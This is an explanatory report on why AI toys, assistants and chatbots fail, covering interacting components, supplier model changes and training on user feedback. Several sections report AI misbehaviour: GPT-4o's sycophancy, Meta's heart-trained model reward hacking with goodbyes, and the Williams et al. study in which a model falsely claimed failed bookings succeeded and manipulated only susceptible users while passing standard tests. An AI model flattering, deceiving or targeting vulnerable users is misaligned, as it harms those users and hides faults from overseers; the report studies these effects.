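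The number of test conversations needed depends on the size of the effect. If the failure rate rises from 10 to 60 per cent, 20 conversations of each kind would usually be enough to show it. If it rises from 1 to 2 per cent, testers would need about 2,300 of each kind. At half an hour per conversation, the two longer kinds would take one tester about 2,300 hours, more than a year of full-time work, so a maker would need software to play the child.

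## Faults that arise when parts or machines interact

A product can also go wrong before a conversation has had time to drift. My Baby Bunny, the plush toy the BBC tested in November 2026, had answered only three questions about babies when it produced its self-harm message. Faults like this can arise when parts that each work properly interact.

Telephone engineers encountered this problem in the 1980s and called it feature interaction. Call waiting plays a tone when a second call arrives during the first, while call forwarding can send calls to another number whenever the line is busy. Each works well alone, but if a customer has both, a second call triggers contradictory instructions. Home devices can conflict in the same way. If a heater warms a room to 21 degrees and an air conditioner cools it to 20, both may run all day, although neither is faulty.

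### My Baby Bunny's crisis message

According to NDTV's *AI Toy For Children Makes Chilling 'Killing You' Remark When Stress Tested*, reporter Nicola Bryan asked the toy how babies were made, and it mentioned a sperm and an egg. When she asked what a sperm was, the toy called it a tiny cell from a man's body and added advice about whom to tell if fluid was leaking from the body. She asked how the sperm meets the egg, and the toy replied, "I can't help with explicit sexual details," so she asked what "sexual" meant.

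The toy had introduced the word itself. One safeguard used language that a three-year-old would not know to refuse a question, and the obvious follow-up set off another. Refusing to give sexual details to a small child is sensible, and so is sending a suicidal child to an adult.

| Step | What happened | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The toy refused a question, using the word "sexual" | Established |
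| 2 | The reporter asked what the word meant | Established |
| 3 | Software turned her speech into text, rightly or wrongly | Inferred |
| 4 | Some part of the toy treated the text as a sign of self-harm | Inferred |
| 5 | The toy spoke a crisis message | Established |
| 6 | The reporter corrected it and the toy apologised | Established |

The BBC could not ask anyone about steps 3 and 4 because it could not find the manufacturer, even after contacting the website that sold the toy, people in the industry and companies that might have made it (Stan, 2026, *AI teddy for three-year-olds gave unprompted self-harm reply, BBC finds*). Reports also disagree about the name. IBTimes UK treats Doubao as a second toy with an unknown maker, while Stan and NDTV say that Doubao is the toy sold as My Baby Bunny.

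Stan writes that the toy appeared to mishear the reporter, which would put the error at step 3. "Sexual" and "suicidal" begin and end with similar sounds, so a speech recogniser might confuse them. If the safety system misread the conversation, as IBTimes UK suggests, the error was at step 4.

A few details favour mishearing as the explanation. Tabletowo's *Planujesz zakup zabawki z AI dla dziecka?*, a Polish account of the test, says that the toy was slow to answer and fell back on "I'm here for you" when it could not process a question, so it evidently had trouble with other questions too. "I can't help with killing you" would be a strange line for a writer to script, but a language model might well produce it in reply to a text such as "kill me". The toy also apologised when Bryan objected that she had said nothing about harming herself, whereas a crude filter that reacts to words about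 self-harm would probably have sent the crisis message again. None of this is strong evidence, and the maker could settle the matter by reading the log.

Speech recognisers can also produce sentences that nobody spoke. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested OpenAI's Whisper, a widely used recogniser, and found that about 1 per cent of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences with no basis in the recording. Of these inventions, 38 per cent were harmful, for instance because they described violence. Nobody outside the company knows which recogniser My Baby Bunny uses, but any toy that passes invented text to a language model may give a reasonable answer to something a child never said.

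### Two ways of hearing "Hey Miko"

When Miko 3 mistook its own name for "CS GO" and described a dance from the shooting game, the fault was easier to trace because the robot shows the text it has recognised on its screen. Murray and colleagues report that this happened to several testers, including one who had already used a feature meant to tune the robot to his voice. The spoken words, the recognised text and the reply are therefore known, but the cause of the recognition error is not.

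A likely reason is that speech recognisers combine two kinds of evidence, how well some words fit the sound and how common those words are:

P(words given sound) ∝ P(sound given words) × P(words)

If the sound fitted "Hey Miko" 20 times better than "CS GO", but "CS GO" were 50 times as common in the recogniser's training text, the recogniser would favour "CS GO" by 2.5 to 1. It would be working as its developers wanted, since the more common phrase is the right one in most recordings, though not when someone is addressing a toy with an unusual name.

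Miko 3 starts its chatbot only after somebody says "Hello Miko" or "Hey Miko", so some part of the robot must have recognised its name. Many voice products use a small detector for the wake phrase and a larger recogniser for the speech that follows. If Miko 3 is built this way, the two parts produced different results from the same sound, and the robot acted on both. Its maker could remove the wake phrase from the text before the language model receives it.

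The age setting, which was five in some of these tests, also failed to stop the error. The robot never mentioned the game's violence, although it once asked a tester whether they enjoyed playing the game. A filter for violent or sexual words would not have blocked a sentence about a fun dance.

Another of Miko 3's responses may have a similar cause. When a tester said "I want to play with my friends", the robot started a nursery rhyme video. Murray and colleagues could not tell whether the company meant the video to draw back children who were trying to leave. The robot also plays videos on request, so one part of its software may have taken "play" as a command.

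### Alexa's laugh, message and challenge

In early 2018, owners of Amazon's Echo speakers, which run the voice assistant Alexa, reported that the speakers laughed for no reason. Amazon explained in March that Alexa could, in rare cases, mistake other speech for "Alexa, laugh". The laugh was a planned feature that worked correctly once Alexa registered the command. Some owners said they had been asking Alexa to turn off the lights when it laughed, which fits Amazon's explanation, but others said they had not spoken to the speaker at all.

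Amazon disabled the short command and replaced it with "Alexa, can you laugh?", because a longer phrase is harder to match by accident. It also made Alexa say "Sure, I can laugh" before laughing, which helped startled owners understand what had happened but did not prevent mistakes.

In a longer chain of errors reported that May, an Echo in Portland, Oregon, recorded a couple's private conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees. Amazon said the speaker woke at a word resembling "Alexa" and then mistook part of the conversation for a request to send a message. According to Amazon, it asked aloud who the message was for, matched more of the conversation to a name in the contact list, asked for confirmation and heard "right". The wife said she never heard it ask anything.

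The confirmation question was supposed to catch this kind of mistake, but it failed because the software that had misheard the request also had to interpret the answer. Suppose that, after waking by mistake, a speaker has a 1 in 100 chance of making each of the next three errors. If the errors were independent, all three would follow one in a million false activations. Ten million speakers that each woke by mistake once a day would then send ten such messages a day. The real odds were presumably much lower, since few people have reported anything similar. The errors are also not independent, because a noisy room or a muffled microphone makes all of them more likely.

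Daniel Dubois and colleagues played more than 100 hours of television to several smart speakers for *When Speakers Are All Ears* (2020) and found that the speakers activated by mistake about once an hour.

In December 2021, Kristin Livdahl's ten-year-old daughter had been doing exercise challenges from a video and asked the family's Echo for another. Alexa heard the request correctly but suggested a potentially lethal trick involving a coin and an electrical socket. Livdahl was in the room, and her daughter did not try it.

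The answer came from a page on a news site, Our Community Now, that warned parents about the trick. The girl's request, Alexa's reply and the source are established. Amazon called the reply an error and said it had fixed it, but did not publish the details, so the steps between the request and the reply are inferred. The search software probably found a page that described a challenge, as the girl had asked, and another program picked out the sentence describing it. Alexa quoted that sentence accurately but did not read out the warning, which was elsewhere on the page.

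Products that use language models can still fail when each part works roughly as intended. In May 2024, Google's AI Overviews, which summarise search results, suggested mixing glue into pizza sauce to keep the cheese on. Readers traced the suggestion to an old joke on the discussion site Reddit. The search had found a page about cheese sliding off pizza, and the model had summarised it fairly well.

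### Photographs and changing voices

Some reports contain too little detail to tell an interaction from an ordinary bug. According to ConsumerAffairs, PIRG's testers found that the camera in the Ropet Kamomo, a robot pet, unexpectedly took pictures even with a setting called Minor Mode switched on. The article gives no cause. Minor Mode may govern only what the pet says, while a separate program runs the camera. In that case both would be working as designed, and parents would be surprised because they had reasonably assumed the setting covered everything. If the setting was supposed to block the camera, it simply failed. PIRG's Danny Katz told Denver7 that some AI toys had taken pictures when testers did not expect it, but he did not name them.

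Changes of voice are just as hard to explain from outside. Raicu's *Bunnies that Switch Voices, Sunflowers that Claim to Be Cacti* mentions the bunnies only in its title, but it describes a plush toy, tested by NBC News, that repeatedly lowered its voice to insist that Taiwan is part of China. Somebody may well have planned the statement, since the toy sometimes indicated that it was programmed to reflect the values of the Chinese Communist Party. The lower voice is less likely to have been planned. Some speech software chooses a tone to suit the text, and might read a solemn declaration more quietly than a joke.

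A toy could change language through a similar chain. Suppose a child mumbles one short word and the recogniser labels it as Chinese. The language model answers in Chinese, because models usually reply in the language of the question, and the speech software then selects its Chinese voice. Every part after the recogniser has worked correctly on its input. The Chinese reply also stays in the context window, which makes further Chinese replies more likely.

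Some newer models take in sound and produce sound with no text in between. This removes some of the connections between parts, but creates other ways for a voice to change. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes rare cases during testing in which the model began imitating the user's voice. OpenAI added a separate check that compares the output with the approved voice and stops the reply if they differ.

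### The honking car park

In the summer of 2024, Waymo began parking its driverless taxis in a small San Francisco car park between busy periods. Neighbours soon complained that the cars were honking at one another, sometimes at four in the morning. Sophia Tung, a software engineer whose home overlooked the car park, streamed it live on YouTube.

Waymo said it had recently introduced a feature to prevent low-speed collisions, which made a car honk if another car reversed towards it and came too close. Vishay Nihalani, a director at the company, said that the feature had worked well in the city, but that Waymo had not quite anticipated how often its cars would honk in its own car parks.

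That explanation accounts for the start of the sequence. One taxi reverses towards a parking space while a second waits behind it, and the second honks as the gap between them shrinks.

The following explanation is a reconstruction. On a street, a reversing car usually has a human driver, who hears the horn and stops. In the car park, the reversing car was another Waymo, which had presumably already detected the car behind and would have stopped in time anyway. The horn gave it no new information, so it kept manoeuvring. If the car behind backed away to make room, it would approach a third taxi, which would follow the same rule and honk. This could continue even if no car reacted to the horns, because each movement changed the gaps around the other cars. Waymo said it had updated the software to reduce the noise, but turning off the horns would not by itself have stopped the cars from moving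 back and forth.

The number of honks can grow much faster than the number of cars. Suppose that each taxi reverses into a space once a night, with a 5 per cent chance of coming too close to any particular other taxi. Four taxis form 12 combinations of a reversing car and a waiting one, which gives an average of 0.6 honks a night. Forty taxis form 1,560 combinations, which gives an average of 78 honks, so ten times as many cars produce 130 times as many honks. The increase would be smaller in a very large car park, because cars far apart would never come near each other.

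The cars' identical software also matters. Forty Waymos all honk at a reversing car at the same distance, whereas among forty human drivers, some would honk, some would wait and others would wave it in. A test with one Waymo in ordinary traffic could show that the rule was useful without revealing how a group of them would behave.

A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 exposed a similar problem. Waymo's cars can treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from the company's remote staff. This precaution is sensible when one car meets one broken light, but the power cut put out lights across much of the city, and many cars sent requests at about the same time. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the requests formed a backlog, and some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion.

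### Why combinations outnumber parts

Even a simple talking toy can have ten parts that affect what it does: a microphone, a speech recogniser, a system prompt, a language model, a memory, a filter, speech software, a camera, a companion app and an internet connection. A company can test each of these alone. The number of groups is much larger. For n parts:

pairs = n(n − 1)/2

triples = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6

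| Parts | Pairs | Triples | All groups of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 26 |
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 1,013 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 1,048,555 |

Adding an eleventh part to the toy gives the maker one more part to inspect, but it also creates ten new pairs of parts and 45 new groups of three. In the GoLabs panda, for example, the seemingly modest addition of a memory apparently also allowed weakened safeguards to survive a restart.

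These totals exaggerate the difficulty somewhat, because many groups never interact. Richard Kuhn, Dolores Wallace and Albert Gallo examined failures in several kinds of software in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004). One or two conditions were enough to trigger most of the failures, and none needed more than six. That makes testing more manageable. Ten settings with three options each have 59,049 possible combinations, but 15 well-chosen tests can include every pair of options.

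This works for settings but much less well for speech, because a child's next sentence does not come from a fixed list of options. My Baby Bunny's message required at least a refusal containing the word "sexual", a user who asked about the word, and a component that misinterpreted the question. Even with a list of every component, a tester would have had to think of that question to find the fault.

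### When a supplier changes a part

A toy can stop working properly even if its maker tested it thoroughly and changed nothing, because the language model usually runs on another company's servers, and the speech recogniser and the filter may too. If a supplier replaces one of ten parts, nine of the 45 possible pairs of parts and 36 of the 120 possible groups of three include a part the toy maker has never tested.

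Replacing a part can cause a fault even when the new part is no worse than the old one. Suppose a robot's model begins each reply with a mood in square brackets, such as "[happy]", and the robot's software removes the tag and changes the face to match. If an improved model uses round brackets instead, the software no longer recognises the mood, so the robot keeps a blank face and says "happy" aloud at the start of the reply. The supplier's own tests would show only that the model was better at conversation.

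Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou documented a fault of this kind in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). They gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same programming problems and ran the unedited replies as programs. The share that ran fell from 52 to 10 per cent. Much of the drop came from formatting marks that the June version put around its code, which help people read the reply but stop a computer from running it. Critics correctly pointed out that this was not evidence that the model had become worse at programming, but a product that ran those replies automatically would still have broken.

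Suppliers often let customers choose a fixed version of a model, identified by its release date. This postpones the problem, because suppliers eventually retire old versions and customers then have to switch to newer ones. A small toy company may instead choose the label that always points to the latest version, because it is cheaper to maintain, or buy the model through an intermediary that makes the choice for it.

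FoloToy's Kumma bear shows how much a toy's behaviour can depend on its language model. The bear used OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, but owners could select other models through a web page. When Murray and colleagues switched it to Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, and asked how to light a match, the bear gave step-by-step instructions. It called the listener "little buddy" and compared blowing out the match to blowing out a birthday candle. The friendly manner probably came from FoloToy's instructions, and the knowledge of matches from Mistral's training. The testers did not report asking GPT-4o the same question, so the comparison is incomplete. The bear's voice and appearance would have stayed the same after a change of model, and its owner would have had no way to know which of its earlier answers still held.

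## What happens when products are trained on users' reactions

A supplier can turn users' reactions, such as pressing a thumbs-up button, adding a heart or coming back the next day, into a reward signal for further training. It then trains the model to give more of the answers that people liked, and users react in turn to the slightly changed product.

The robot dog learned to shake its head through such a feedback loop in a single household. A chatbot's users share one model, so training on some users' reactions also affects people who never press a feedback button, and most people don't. Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) found in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that users gave a heart to only about one in a thousand of the Meta AI chatbot's messages.

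### What Tay learned and what it repeated

Microsoft's Tay is the usual example of a chatbot that its users corrupted. The company put it on Twitter on 23 March 2016, in the character of a young American woman, and took it offline within a day because it was posting racist and sexist messages. Microsoft had promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", and IBTimes UK joked in *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour and talks about what went* that Tay had learned too much, too fast.

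But some of Tay's offensive messages required no learning. When users wrote "repeat after me", Tay posted whatever came next, according to The Johns Hopkins News-Letter's *Microsoft creates human-like chatbot* (2016). Peter Lee, a vice-president at Microsoft, admitted that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one. The behaviour was latent, because a fresh copy of Tay would have done the same. It was also misuse, because users chose the words.

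Other messages are harder to explain. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* says that Tay began by parroting people and later produced offensive lines of its own. The *Guardian* reported one exchange in which somebody asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay answered that he had learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler. Nobody had dictated that reply, but Tay hadn't necessarily learned it from its users. It may have come from text that Microsoft collected before the launch, from other people's stored messages or from earlier in the same conversation.

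Asking an unused copy of Tay the same question would have helped to separate these explanations. Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)* records that Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online a week later, and that it posted about drugs. Outsiders could not tell whether this version still held anything from the first day, so its posts don't settle which explanation is right. Tay is therefore good evidence of what hostile users can do with a carelessly designed feature, but weak evidence about training on users' reactions. OpenAI has published much more about its own case.

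### The GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, and unintentionally made the chatbot noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter users and agree with them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also had the unintended effects of validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger, urging them towards impulsive acts and reinforcing negative emotions.

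OpenAI trains its models partly by having them write answers to prompts, scoring the answers with several reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal affects how the trained model behaves.

The April update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and more recent data. One was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI examined it alone, but the company's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not publish the weights of the signals, so outsiders cannot check this explanation or tell how much the ratings contributed.

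OpenAI's automated tests of the new version looked good, though none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. The small group seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' concerns and later called this the wrong decision.

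The good A/B result was weaker evidence than it seemed. Such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people use the product. The company had just trained the model to earn more thumbs-up, so a flattering model would do well in the test for the same reason it had done well in training.

Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprinted *New York Times* investigation, describes many candidate versions of the model, one of which, called HH, stood out in the A/B test. Four employees said that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back daily. The Decoder's summary of the investigation, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone warned that HH was too sycophantic. OpenAI says that its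 hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers worried more about tone and style. The accounts agree that testers had doubts and that the company went ahead, but they differ on how specific the warning was.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which immediately reduced the worst effects. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to The Decoder, the restored model also had problems with sycophancy.

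In a short first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. It published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May. In a commentary with the same title, Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI had apparently never trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in this way before, despite collecting them for years. However, the first explanation mentions these ratings as an ordinary part of how OpenAI shapes its models, so the only change may have been making them a separate reward.

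### How flattery overtakes candour

Invented numbers show how a helpful signal can tip a model into flattery. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on thumbs-up, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs-up has a share w of the total weight, then:

candid total = 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering total = 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

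The totals are equal when w is one third, so training favours candour at lower weights and flattery at higher ones. A company that raised the weight in steps from 0.1 to 0.3 would find that training still favoured candour each time, and might conclude that a slightly higher weight would do no harm.

The same example shows how two changes that each look safe can have a bad effect together. The first gives thumbs-up ratings a quarter of the weight. The second, perhaps new training data, slightly raises flattery's score on the main reward, to 0.7.

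| Changes made | Candid total | Flattering total |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Thumbs-up weight of 0.25 | 0.725 | 0.675 |
| Main reward more generous to flattery | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Both | 0.725 | 0.75 |

Flattery wins only in the last row, and by just 0.025. Training can turn even such a small lead into a large change in behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse a standard way of training on human preferences, in which an ideal training run changes the probability of each answer according to its reward r:

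probability after training ∝ probability before × e^(βr)

β measures the strength of the training. Suppose that 10 per cent of answers were flattering at the start and that β is 100. Either change alone would reduce that share to less than 0.1 per cent, but both together would raise it to 58 per cent. Real training runs only approximate this formula, but it shows why a company could test each change separately and find nothing wrong.

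Shapira and colleagues proved that training makes a model agree more with users' false beliefs exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average value of e^(βr) than correcting ones, where r is an answer's reward and β is how strongly training favours high rewards. For a set of prompts, the condition applies to a weighted average. When β is small, this amounts to comparing average rewards, but when β is large, a few answers with very high rewards can decide the outcome. Suppose half of a model's answers are candid and always score 0.6, while the other half are flattering, with nine in ten scoring 0.5 and the rest scoring 1. The flattering answers have the lower average, 0.55, and with β at 2 their share of all answers falls slightly, to 49 per cent. With β at 10, it rises to 85 per cent. A short trial run could therefore show flattery falling even though full training would increase it.

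A reward model learns to predict which answers people will choose when they compare them, so if those people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, it will learn to reward agreement. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that higher rewards for agreement were common and shifted behaviour in every set-up they tried. The effect is small when the model being trained is confident of the facts regardless of what the user believes, because it then gives very few agreeing answers for training to amplify.

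They also worked out the smallest correction that stops training from increasing this kind of agreement, which is a penalty on answers that endorse a false belief. In the last row of the table, a penalty of 0.025 on the flattering answer would be enough. To apply the penalty, the trainer must recognise when a user's belief is false, which is harder for a business plan than for arithmetic.

### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

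Han and colleagues measured the trade-off with real users. They built a reward model that predicted whether a reply would receive a heart, then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model. The rewards for helpfulness and safety had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in all three versions, and only the weight on hearts differed. Each version then answered about a million prompts from users of Meta AI.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million replies | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
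|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | None | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | about 1,100 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 28 per cent in the last version, an increase of only 280 per million replies. The model also became bubblier and used more exclamation marks, including in the 99.9 per cent of replies that drew no heart.

A model trained on users' heart reactions learned to say goodbye more often, though nobody had asked for this. People often add a heart as they finish a conversation, so in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average one to have a heart. The farewell was a sign that a pleasant chat was over, but it hadn't made the chat pleasant. In one conversation, a user typed gibberish several times, and the most heavily trained version repeatedly wished them well and said goodbye. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half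 as many follow-up questions as the original.

Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that a model raises its score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. This case would have been hard to predict. Critics of training on users' reactions usually worry that products will discourage people from leaving, but this one encouraged them to leave because of a detail of how people use a heart button.

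Training on heart reactions also conflicted with safeguards. Users seldom add a heart to a refusal, so the reward model sometimes gave correct refusals low scores. Filtering the training data barely helped, and Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. A toy maker that trained on children's delight would have the same problem, because young children are unlikely to be delighted when a toy bear refuses to talk about something dangerous, such as matches.

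### Different answers for susceptible users

A model can do more harm if it can tell which users will reward a bad answer. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe, talk to other language models playing users. The simulated users gave thumbs up or down, and the researchers trained the model on these ratings, then repeated the process with the new version.

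The conversations covered four kinds of use, divided into 28 narrower settings such as theft or substance abuse. In the first, users talked to the chatbot as they might to a therapist. In the second, they asked it to book a trip using a tool that always failed. In the third, they wanted advice on whether to try something harmful, and in the fourth, they asked political questions that revealed their own opinions.

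Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The model encouraged users in the therapy setting to act on destructive urges, and it agreed with extreme political views. It also claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, because the simulated users could not see the errors and gave a thumbs-up.

At first, every simulated user rewarded such answers. To make the therapy setting more realistic, the researchers then reduced the share of users who did so, to as low as 2 per cent. The model still learned to identify those users from clues in their background and give them harmful encouragement, while behaving properly with nearly everyone else.

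Training on users' reactions can teach a model to behave harmfully only with the users who reward it. Suppose 98 users in 100 give a thumbs-up only to a responsible answer, and the other two only to a harmful one. A model that is responsible with everybody gets 98 thumbs-up, and one that is harmful with everybody gets two. Only a model that distinguishes between the groups can get all 100, so training keeps pushing it to do so. Somebody who then reads 50 conversations chosen at random has a 36 per cent chance of seeing none from the users who reward harmful answers.

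Two obvious remedies did not work well. Williams and colleagues mixed in examples of safe behaviour, up to three quarters of the training data, but this reduced the harm only a little. They also had another model remove conversations it judged harmful before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking setting it led the chatbot to stop lying about bookings and instead subtly discourage people from travelling, for example by mentioning the weather in New York.

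Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed little or no change in the harmful models. When only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the models' scores did not differ from the original model's. Models that had also received the safety examples could look safer than before, although they still did harm in the therapy setting.

These results come from simulations, and the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble. They gave the susceptible users backgrounds that hinted at gullibility or dependence on the chatbot, although they report that the exact clue did not matter. They also concede that their set-up for advice on harmful acts was unrealistic. We therefore cannot infer from the experiment how often this happens in products. It does show that such targeting can arise without anyone intending it, from ordinary thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, when a small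 minority of users approve of harmful responses. The effect also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

### Predictions that change what they predict

So far, only the model has changed, not the users' preferences. In a full feedback loop, the product also changes those preferences, or at least which people use it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a mathematical theory of such effects, in which a prediction is called performative if it influences the outcome being predicted. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

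Suppose a storytelling toy estimates what share of children's requests will be for dinosaur stories, and suggests dinosaurs that often. If it never suggested them, 20 per cent of requests would be for dinosaurs, and every extra ten points in its estimate add five points to the real share:

actual share = 0.2 + 0.5 × estimated share

The maker starts with an estimate of 20 per cent and observes 30. It retrains the toy on the new data, so the toy now suggests dinosaurs 30 per cent of the time, and the real share rises to 35. Further rounds give 37.5 and 38.75 per cent, approaching 40. An estimate of 40 per cent produces a share of 40 per cent, so retraining no longer changes the estimate. Perdomo and colleagues call this kind of fixed point performative stability.

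At the fixed point, the toy predicts exactly what the children ask for, so the maker's data look perfect, even though half of the demand for dinosaurs comes from the toy's own suggestions. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares such points to echo chambers, in which nothing people hear challenges what they already believe.

Economists knew in the 1950s that a fixed point must exist in a simple case like this one if the outcome responds to the prediction without sudden jumps. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining will reach it if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. In the dinosaur example, the response is weak enough because the factor of 0.5 is smaller than 1, so each round halves the remaining gap.

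Without such conditions, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is above one half and 1 whenever it is below, so the prediction swings between 1 and 0 forever as the model is retrained. A toy might do something similar if children grew very tired of whatever it promoted and missed whatever it dropped. Its maker would see one craze after another and might never realise that the toy was causing them.

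A stable prediction also does not necessarily have the smallest error. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, with numbers filled in here, a coin's chance of landing heads is 70 per cent plus a quarter of the amount by which the published forecast exceeds 50 per cent. The stable forecast is about 77 per cent, because heads then come up about 77 per cent of the time. If the forecast is 90 per cent, heads come up only 80 per cent of the time, but the average squared error is lower (0.170 against 0.179) because the higher forecast makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

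The ordinary way for a company to improve its predictions is to learn what its users want, but it can also push them towards wanting something that its model predicts well. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the first method learning and the second steering. The company's error figures alone do not show which has happened. A good match between predictions and outcomes also does not prove that a model is useful. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a model can pass very strict checks of that match while having the largest error of any model available.

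The data can also shift because some users leave, even if nobody's taste changes. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users, half of whom like flattery, and an update makes it more flattering. Each month, 10 per cent of the users who like flattery leave, as do 30 per cent of the others. After three months, 68 per cent of the remaining users like flattery. If the company trains on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, it will find stronger support for flattery than it had before the update.

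Nobody has shown that GPT-4o went through this feedback loop more than once. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, before users' reactions to the flattering version could do much to shape another. The episode is good evidence that users' reactions change the model. Evidence that the changed model then alters users' reactions comes mostly from theory and from other systems, such as traffic forecasts that send drivers onto the same empty road.

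### Loops that need no retraining

A feedback loop can also run while the model's weights stay fixed, because its earlier answers and the reactions to them can return to it as text. Alexander Pan and colleagues described this in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024). In one experiment, a model wrote social media posts, saw which had attracted more engagement, and used that information to write new ones. Over repeated rounds, the posts became more engaging but also more toxic. The model received no training between rounds, so testing its answers to single prompts would have missed the change.

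Persistent memory could similarly lead a household product to adopt a user's mistakes. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested this with generated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief about science, medicine or morality. Three commercial memory systems extracted notes from each conversation, and a model answered a related question with those notes in its prompt. The researchers counted how often the model abandoned a correct answer for the user's mistake.

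GPT-5.2 did this on 5.7 per cent of the moral questions when it had the full conversation in its context, and on 41.2 per cent when it had notes from a memory system called Mem0 instead. With the other two memory systems, the rates were 34.3 and 18.1 per cent. On the science and medical questions, the rate stayed below 4 per cent with every system, probably because the model had firmer knowledge of those subjects to counter the notes.

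Mem0's notes tended to preserve what the user believed and omit the correction. Its notes on a moral conversation averaged only 47 tokens, so the amount of text was not the cause. In a further test on the moral questions, Mem0's results were almost the same whether the assistant in the original conversation had supported the user's mistake or criticised it. When the user had admitted the mistake, however, the rate fell from 42.1 to 6.9 per cent. Including the assistant's side of the conversation in the notes, or storing a summary of the whole exchange, also reduced the problem.

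These conversations were artificial, but Jain and colleagues found a similar effect with real ones they had collected. They asked models for advice on personal conflicts in which other people had judged the user to be in the wrong. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had no stored information, 30 per cent of its answers did not suggest any fault on the user's part. That share was 45 percentage points higher when the model had a memory profile of the user. The increase was 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini, which had started at 73 per cent. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change.

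Both experiments measured a single pass through the loop. In a home, the loop could continue. If the software confirms a user's mistake, the user may state it more firmly the next day and give the software another note to store. In the case of GPT-4o, OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

Making a model less deferential to users might also make it less responsive to good evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) treats deference to users as part of models' more general tendency to revise their answers to fit any new information in the context. When an apparently reliable source contradicted the user in the same prompt, models more often sided with the source. Bensal and colleagues' results fit this view, since accurate notes changed wrong answers to right ones on 72 to 87 per cent of the moral questions.

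### What feedback is good for

Companies have good reasons to use users' reactions despite these problems. Hired raters follow written guidelines, and Han and colleagues argue that the raters' judgements may not match what ordinary users want. Real users also ask about things that no tester thought of. According to OpenAI, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Within two days of the full GPT-4o release, the company learned of problems that its automated tests and A/B trial had not shown.

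Ratings from a large number of users can also reveal problems that a tester would miss. Suppose an update makes a home assistant give more bad answers about train times, raising the share of train-time answers that get a thumbs-down from 1 to 3 per cent. A tester who tries 50 questions about trains will probably notice nothing, since the expected number of bad ratings rises only from 0.5 to 1.5. Among 10,000 answers to users, the expected number rises from 100 to 300, which is easy to detect.

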